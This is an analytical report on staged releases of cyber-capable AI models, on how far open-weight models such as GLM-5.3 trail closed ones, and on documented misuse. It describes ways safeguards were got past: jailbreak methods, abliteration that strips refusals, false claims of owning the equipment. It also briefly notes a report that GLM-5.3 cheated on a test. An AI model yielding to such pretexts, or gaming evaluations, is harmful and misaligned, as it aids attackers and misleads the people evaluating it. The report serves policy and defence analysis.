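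How much restriction harms defenders depends on what they lack. A wider Glasswing would have helped them if they had lacked only the means to find flaws, but maintainers were asking for fewer reports, and in June Jeff Williams, founder of the security organisation OWASP, told Infosecurity Magazine that most organisations "still remediate at human speed". Generally available models could help with the repairs. Customers used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they were fixing their own code and needed no volunteer's approval. The case against restriction is stronger for urgent work like Hugging Face's investigation, where a refusal delays the response by hours, and for authorised simulated attacks, which need the same abilities that safeguards block.

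### Trusted access in October

Anthropic responded on 6 October by merging Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted professionals looser safeguards on its less capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as investigating incidents and confirming flaws. It is open to security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access removes most blocks for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, with Anthropic and the US government jointly reviewing each applicant.

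Anthropic tested how much each tier allows by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Without membership in either tier, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The results show that a defender who needs to rehearse an attack gets little from Defense Access. They don't measure wrongful refusals, because the test used only simulated attacks, which only Red Team Access permits.

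The tiers could also teach Anthropic more about misuse than Glasswing did, since they admit many more people and the company expects to answer Defense applications within days. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already approved to use its strongest models without data retention are exempt until a system that lets customers store the data themselves arrives later in the autumn. Applicants must still prove who they are, so the least trustworthy users will mostly stay outside the tiers.

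Anthropic now offers the public Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and still requires verification for the less restricted versions. The first stage of the Mythos rollout has thus become permanent, as the first stage of Voice Engine's rollout did. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, whatever their record, but they can download GLM-5.3.

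## Capability comparisons: how long the head start lasts

Anthropic's head start with Mythos Preview lasted 20 weeks if GLM-5.3 counts as a comparable model, and longer if it doesn't. Testers try to settle whether two models are comparable with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to many models. The results also help show whether 20 weeks is typical.

Testers usually measure the head start by taking a new open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so a tester who judged them equal would report a lag of just over four months.

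A lag can be measured only for closed models that a rival has caught. In June 2026 no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, so the calculation for GLM-5.2 left that model out. But a developer planning a staged rollout wants to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, and an average of past lags leaves out any model that nobody has caught yet. The lag is also shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

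### The British study of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that it considered likely to be the most capable open-weight models at cyber tasks. It gave them 70 short tasks, each covering a skill such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit or reverse-engineering a compiled program. Eighteen tasks need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

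GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the comparison at the top level used only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each, the open models still matched the same closed models.

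AISI also ran the models against simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the strongest cyber models even then.

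AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed. AISI also considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few networks. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track during a long task.

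The open models were cheaper at their developers' list prices. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its real costs may have differed.

AISI lists several limits. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune them for the tests. Attackers have every reason to tune them, so the real gap is probably a little shorter. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result also doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

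The study covers only cyber ability, and AISI warns against extending its findings to other fields. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones.

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. While it lasts, defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This works only if the closed model's developer gives defenders early access or keeps attackers out. If everyone gets the closed model on the same day and its safeguards are weak, defenders get no head start.

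### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 is the best-measured open-weight model, but estimates of its lag vary by evaluator. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but to the older GPT-5.2 on overall ability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.4.

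| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, as charted by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |

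DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap varies even more, from 2.2 months on yaroslavvb's chart, the smallest there, to more than seven months on AISI's network. The largest gap on the chart was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

Averages over many models fall in a narrower range. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

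These averages are less precise than they look. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Individual scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Errors common to all models would cancel out in a comparison, but the data still don't justify quoting a lag to a tenth of a month.

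Lags on cyber tasks tend to be longer. Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry used Epoch's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

The newest general figures still vary widely. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

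### Had GLM-5.3 caught Mythos Preview?

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The weights came out in late August, and four months earlier was late April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of six to seven months goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed outside Anthropic. Glasswing's head start had therefore roughly ended by late August if CAISI's estimate is right, but not if Barry's is.

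Tests of exploit-writing allow a more direct comparison. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model builds the most powerful exploit it can from each flaw and scores a point for each of 16 milestones it reaches. The last is full control, which lets the attacker run any code. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones and Mythos Preview reached 57.2%.

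Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier figure for GLM-5.2 was lower, so repeated tests of one model can differ by a few points. Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

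A month later, GLM-5.3 did much better in Anthropic's tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. On a second, private Anthropic benchmark, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The second test can separate GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview from the previous generation, but it had too few successes to separate them from each other.

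Anthropic has conflicting interests in this result. A dangerous rival model that anyone can download strengthens its argument for restricting such models and makes Glasswing look well timed. But reporting that a cheaper competitor nearly equals Mythos Preview can't help Anthropic's sales, even if Anthropic had a stronger model by then.

Mythos Preview built complete exploits in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the best models in the joint British and American test took full control on about half of the flaws. Some of those models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, but if Anthropic's set-up held Mythos Preview back, the near-tie may understate the gap.

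Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks and has no rival model, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) calls this Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had begun to see similar progress in closed models eight months earlier, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a test that differed from GLM-5.3's.

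GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than past lags would suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit-writing, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic's results suggest that Z.ai needed less than five months.

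Anthropic's test may have overstated GLM-5.3's abilities, or Z.ai may have made a similar jump. There is some support for the second explanation. Z.ai claims in its model card that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks, although both use the same base model. If so, a rival can gain a great deal in two months through further training alone, and a developer shouldn't count on a larger lead lasting proportionately longer.

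### Why the tests disagree

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The June claim in Sivesind that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos was only about finding flaws, and Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3 showed a larger gap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

Epoch thinks Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but isn't sure how much better it was at finding flaws. It found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. In 21 other organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

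According to Epoch, no benchmark of flaw-finding still leaves the best models room to score higher. Z.ai claims in its model card that GLM-5.3 leads in finding flaws, based on CyberGym, a test in which a model must make a program crash. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test allows. A saturated test makes a lag look shorter than it is. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics benchmark and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but scores so close to the maximum are little help in judging which model is better at mathematics.

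Test material that a model has seen before also distorts scores. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily favour open ones. But in CAISI's coding tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public benchmark and Mythos Preview 89.6%, while on the private one, which CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

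Longer tasks also produce longer lags, as AISI's networks did, because small weaknesses compound over many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model succeeds at each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 95%. A test of single steps would barely separate them, but over 32 consecutive steps the first would succeed about 52% of the time and the second about 19%.

The software and budget around a model can matter more than the lag. Lyptus measured the task length, in human working time, at which models succeed 50% of the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it was about three hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. A criminal group that spends five times as much as the testers could therefore get more from an open-weight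 model than its measured lag implies. Users of closed models can also spend more, but an attacker only needs enough capability for the job.

Comparisons can mislead when versions of different ability share a name. Anthropic gave some testers an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and Glasswing's partners later received a much stronger one. Epoch says this difference explains part of the disagreement over whether Mythos was unusual.

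### What remains of the window

Firefox offers a practical test of what defenders lose when an open-weight model catches up. Mozilla publishes the browser's source code, so a security fix is visible before users receive the update that contains it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the published fixes to attack users who hadn't yet received them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out.

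Each success took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome without success, though they don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions. Their Firefox attacks relied on flaws that Mozilla has since repaired, so they should be harder to repeat.

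The result shows that a patch can help attackers. If an attacker with a free model needs two days to build an exploit from the patch, users who take nine weeks to install it, as Landolt and colleagues assumed, are exposed for most of that time. Before such models existed, only people with rare skills or access to a restricted model could do this as quickly. Patches that reached users before GLM-5.3's release were therefore worth more than the same patches published afterwards.

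Defenders can still shorten the delay. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move fixes from test versions to finished ones more quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that may still be too slow. For users who install updates promptly, the developer's release schedule now matters at least as much as the length of the head start.

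### From a matching score to a substitute

Whether a matching model is a real substitute for a misuser also depends on cost, skill and reliability, which benchmarks measure only indirectly.

The low list prices of open-weight models are for using them on someone else's servers, where the host may keep logs. An offender who wants privacy needs their own hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialist chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model of any size scored only three points below the closed leader, but the best that fits on a single server scored 10 points below it, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. A person working at home is therefore much further behind the frontier than the four-month average.

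But renting may be good enough for that person. Ament and colleagues presented their attacks as a security exercise, and no hosting company, including Z.ai, blocked them. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An offender who rents GLM-5.3 gives up some privacy, but the model's refusals would stop few people.

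The skill an attacker needs is harder to judge because experts run the tests. ExploitBench gives a model the flaw, the fix and a prepared copy of the program. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of a security researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing. Epoch's team tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few such hackers could build its $100,000 test environment. Once somebody has built such a tool, though, others can copy or buy it, and the next user may need only the $1,000.

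Reliability matters most when a failed attempt has consequences. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. A one-in-ten success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since seven independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. But a company with a security team might notice the first failure and block further attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

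The head start can therefore end at different times for different crimes. For attacks on small, badly protected companies, Mythos Preview may have had a substitute by late July, when Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. For exploits against a well-defended browser, it probably had no substitute until GLM-5.3 in August, and perhaps none even then. No benchmark measures the substitution share, because it depends on who is using the models.

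### Lags and the length of real stages

Recent lags run from about 13 weeks (Kimi K3.1 Pro) to about 30 weeks (the top of AISI's range), and the common estimate is four months, or about 17 weeks. Only some of the stages and repairs described in earlier sections would fit within that time.

| Stage or task | Length |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's hosted stage for GLM-5.3 | 11 days |
| Mythos Preview with partners only, before the public got a version | 9 weeks |
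| Average interval between GPT-2 releases | 3 months |
| Writing one patch with Mythos Preview, then waiting for users to install it (Landolt and colleagues) | 19 weeks |
| DALL·E 2's waitlist | More than 5 months |
| Best defender-only period for Mythos Preview (Landolt and colleagues) | 24 weeks |

A four-month lag leaves time for one stage like Glasswing's, or for one step of a rollout like GPT-2's. It is two weeks too short to repair an average flaw and get the repair onto users' machines. A seven-month lag would leave time for everything in the table, but a developer can't know in advance which lag it will get. A developer that planned for four months would have overrun its head start by about a month if its rival had been as quick as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

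Four months would be long enough to learn a fair amount about misuse. If serious misuse occurred once a month on average, the chance of seeing none in four months would be about 2%, compared with 70% over Z.ai's 11 days. But Glasswing's vetted partners were unlikely to misuse the model, and the public version was online for only three days before the June shutdown.

Time spent on protection therefore leaves less time for learning, because vetted defenders reveal little about misuse and unvetted users may include attackers. When the lag was nine or ten months, a developer could do one and then the other. With a four-month lag, it may have to choose, or run a closely monitored public version alongside the defenders' stage from the beginning.

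## Observed misuse: do refused users go elsewhere, and can anyone see it?

Benchmarks show what someone could do with a rival's model, but researchers need records of misuse to learn whether the people a developer refuses actually go on to misuse one. Those records are much more complete for some models than for others.

### Who can see misuse

In late 2025 Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign that had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. It shut the accounts, warned the targets and told the authorities. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, there would have been no accounts to shut.

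CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A staged rollout is supposed to produce this kind of learning. By contrast, when the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to give out recipes for chemical weapons, Mindgard had to alert Moonshot, and it had received no reply when CBS published the article.

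This difference biases published counts towards closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse downloaded ones. Providers catch 40 of the first 100, and outsiders discover two of the others. Anyone counting published cases would conclude that about 95% of misuse involves hosted models, when the true figure is half. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years. No developer could compile such a count for private copies of its model, however often they were misused.

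Researchers can learn about misuse from attackers' mistakes without relying on the provider. Programs such as Claude Code save a log of the user's prompts on the user's own computer, and Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected many such logs for *Keep going bro, you've got this*. In another case, an attacker's AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's whole workspace to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. These methods could also catch people who run models privately, but they catch careless people, who may not choose the same tools as careful ones.

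### Leaving, staying and using both

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator outside OpenAI. In a case study, OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the hackers typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models.

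Other attackers divided the work the opposite way. Cyber Security News (2026) reported a campaign that processed more than 2,500 devices in 106 countries, in which DeepSeek planned the attacks and Claude checked for weaknesses. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), the security company Hunt.io described two more campaigns by Chinese-speaking operators, the first of which combined Claude Code with DeepSeek.

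The most prolific attacker of this kind broke into more than 100 companies in the autumn of 2026, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, says the attacker apparently used both DeepSeek and Claude Code. The AI agents tried more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at about one in twelve, at an estimated cost of $50 per success. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the campaign while searching the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program for directing AI agents.

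These attackers used a rival's model alongside the closed one, whereas the substitution formula treats it only as a replacement. If a campaign runs better with two models, a rival's release can make the first developer's product more useful to criminals, while some of their activity still appears in that developer's logs. But a developer that sees only the planning won't learn whether the plan worked.

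Three cases come closer to showing what people do when a model refuses them. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to break into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and after arguing with it for a long time, the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The agent extracted a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one app. Talos doesn't say whether the uncensored model ran on the attacker's own hardware.

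Another of Talos' subjects kept using the same model after it eventually began to object. This person, who had little programming skill, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic from hijacked Android televisions and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. When the model objected, the user kept insisting that the devices were test machines. The model had already delivered the basic tool by then, so its later refusals did little to protect anyone.

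The attacker Unit 42 described, based in Zhuhai, China, is harder to classify. The attacker relied on DeepSeek, barely tried Claude Code and may have used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably pushed the attacker towards the most permissive model. But DeepSeek is also a natural first choice for someone in China, and the attacker reached the Western tools only through an intermediary's server.

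The substitute, DeepSeek, achieved little. In a session on 7 May 2026, it dropped one target product after finding only 84 installations. It chose another with more than 25,000 installations in China, checked about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. It could not break into any of the three because the forms it needed to attack required a login, though Unit 42 notes that targets with weaker settings would have been compromised. The attacker's confirmed successes, including data stolen from three organisations, came from manual work.

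| Who | Models | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian influence operation (OpenAI) | ChatGPT and a separate video generator | Came back after a ban and used both |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts (OpenAI) | ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Used ChatGPT and looked into DeepSeek for automation |
| Operators of the 106-country campaign (Cyber Security News) | DeepSeek and Claude | Used both |
| Hacker of more than 100 companies (NDTV) | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | Used both |
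| Zhuhai attacker (Unit 42) | Mainly DeepSeek | Met refusals at OpenAI and relied on DeepSeek |
| Attacker of Telegram apps (Talos) | One that refused, then an uncensored one | Left and succeeded |
| Operator of hijacked televisions (Talos) | One that began refusing | Stayed and kept arguing |

Three refused users are too few to calculate what share go elsewhere, particularly because researchers found them through their mistakes. The cases do show that the share is neither zero nor 100%, since some refused users left and succeeded while others stayed.

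Low rates of switching may also mean that refusals were weak, since a criminal who gets help from a hosted model has no reason to look for another. Talos found that most users got what they wanted with a plain claim, such as owning the equipment or taking part in a hacking competition. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. More misusers may leave if developers strengthen their safeguards to the level Anthropic reported in October for Opus 5.5, which blocked all 50 simulated attacks by unverified users. In that case, field evidence from 2025 and early 2026 would understate the substitution share for later models.

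The Zhuhai attacker also sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers, although DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek could therefore see the misuse that OpenAI had turned away, and the obstacle to learning was that the two companies didn't pool what they saw. The obstacle would have been more lasting if the attacker had used downloaded weights.

### What criminals wrote about GLM-5.2

Saxe, who thought GLM-5.2 a greater emergency than Mythos, argued that logging had been the main thing holding attackers back. Even those who could keep opening fake accounts and talk a model into helping knew that the provider might later expose their methods and targets. Running a model as capable as GLM-5.2 on private machines removed that risk. Saxe estimated that eight specialist chips would be enough to run one, and expected criminals to start selling access to such models as they already sell stolen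 passwords.

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios. Some only had to tell it that they wanted to protect their company from password-guessing attacks. Others got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that criminals who had been buying special-purpose malicious chatbots or stolen access to commercial models could now build their own.

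These conversations are evidence of demand but only weak evidence of crimes. They also suggest that many participants were using the model as Z.ai supplied it or renting it from a host, since anyone who had removed its refusals would not need clever wording to get around them. Baker added that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen in real attacks wasn't very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted.

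People who know how can remove a model's refusals without much difficulty, using a technique called "abliteration" that finds and suppresses the internal activity that produces them. After Anthropic applied it to GLM-5.3, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests, and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash refused 14%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated". That count shows how easy such models are to find, but not how many people misuse them, since some of their users are security testers.

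Saxe's argument implies that serious attackers would leave the logged services once they could. Three months after GLM-5.2 came out, the hacker of more than 100 companies apparently had not left. Perhaps attackers never feared the logs that much, or perhaps running a large model privately was still too much trouble. Other attackers may also have left without anyone finding them.

### Sexual images, the longest record

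Open image models have been public since August 2022. Abuse of them is easier to observe than abuse of open models for hacking because offenders share the pictures, so outsiders can find them without seeing the computer that produced them.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, searched one dark-web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*. It found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month. Its analysts examined 11,108 and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law, most of them realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed to make images offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before.

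These counts measure harm but can't be divided exactly between open and closed models, because an image rarely carries proof of which model made it. ElevenLabs could trace a cloned voice to a customer's account, but nobody can do that for an image generated on a home computer. The evidence that open models dominated this abuse in its early years comes mainly from offenders' discussions and the tools they shared.

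*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 adapted versions of open image models, each made to depict a particular real person, on Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, and many of the descriptions signalled that the purpose was to make sexual images without consent. Adapting a model took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

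All these adapted models were open by definition, so the study can't show what share of all deepfakes came from open models. Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures. But with almost 15 million downloads, it is hard to believe that OpenAI's refusal to draw real people kept such images from the public. The substitution share for this kind of misuse was probably high by 2023, at least among people with a suitable computer.

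The users had not necessarily come from DALL·E 2. Some may have asked it for such pictures and been refused, but many probably never tried a service known for refusing. Others may have become interested only when a tool made for the purpose appeared. Stable Diffusion might therefore have increased the number of would-be misusers, which the simple formula treats as fixed. A developer that looked only for departing users in its own logs would have missed these additional people.

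Developers who had held back could still learn from this record. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. One of DALL·E 2's safeguards blocked the names of famous people, but a company that allows customers to upload photographs could learn that no such list would protect a classmate or a former partner. The danger also came largely from adaptation after release, so a company about to publish weights could learn that testing the model as supplied would miss much of the harm. OpenAI still could not learn from this record how often its own filters failed.

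Developers of later open image models had access to the same evidence. The study found adaptations of both Stable Diffusion and Flux, which came out two years later.

### October 2026 and the argument over harm

By the autumn of 2026, GLM-5.3 offered a test of whether making a Mythos-like model available to everyone would be a disaster. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He expected more incidents, but thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. He thought those who feared open weights had made a testable prediction, and that experience with GLM-5.3 was proving it wrong.

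A wave of serious software flaws then became public, and security workers began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was the wrong word for a costly change in how the industry maintains software. He still thought some of the warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". He found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast of chaos more reasonable, though he thought the chaos had so far affected only companies running large digital products.

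Whether October counts against Lambert depends on what happened that month. Many disclosed flaws never lead to an attack, and an attack may not involve AI or may use a closed model. Only attacks that investigators can trace to an open-weight model are direct evidence about open weights.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, caused the most alarm. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that the firm Calif found them using OpenAI's models, in an OpenAI programme that helps maintainers, and that Google's security company Wiz found them using in-house models. Both were defenders using closed models. Details leaked before the PHP developers had finished a repair. Attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to millions, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack,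 and we have very few answers*. Much of the increase therefore followed from the leak and the announcement.

Attempts are also much more common than break-ins, because one automated scanner can make thousands of attempts, while this flaw needs an exploit adapted to each target. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, reports one confirmed campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Wiz had seen no complete successful attack in its own data. Investigators of the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

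| Event in October 2026 | Confirmed harm | Model traced |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | 24 firewalls taken over | None, though there were signs of AI-assisted tools |
| GitLab flaw of the highest severity | No exploitation reported | No attack to trace |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which certifies websites | No malicious use confirmed | No attack to trace |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Yes, though the amount of stolen data is unknown | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code |

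Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Leading closed models did it in hours, but the open models it tested failed. An attacker refused by the closed models in October therefore seems to have had no adequate open substitute, at least for this attack. Hacktron expected the gap to narrow, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of an open model than Hacktron did.

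The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* treats AI-driven attacks as a serious worry because incidents rose soon after AI's hacking skills improved, and because AI lets less skilled people attack many targets at once. It cites a Google estimate that AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws during 2026. It also mentions an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Researchers later showed they could use AI to build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6, but nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI.

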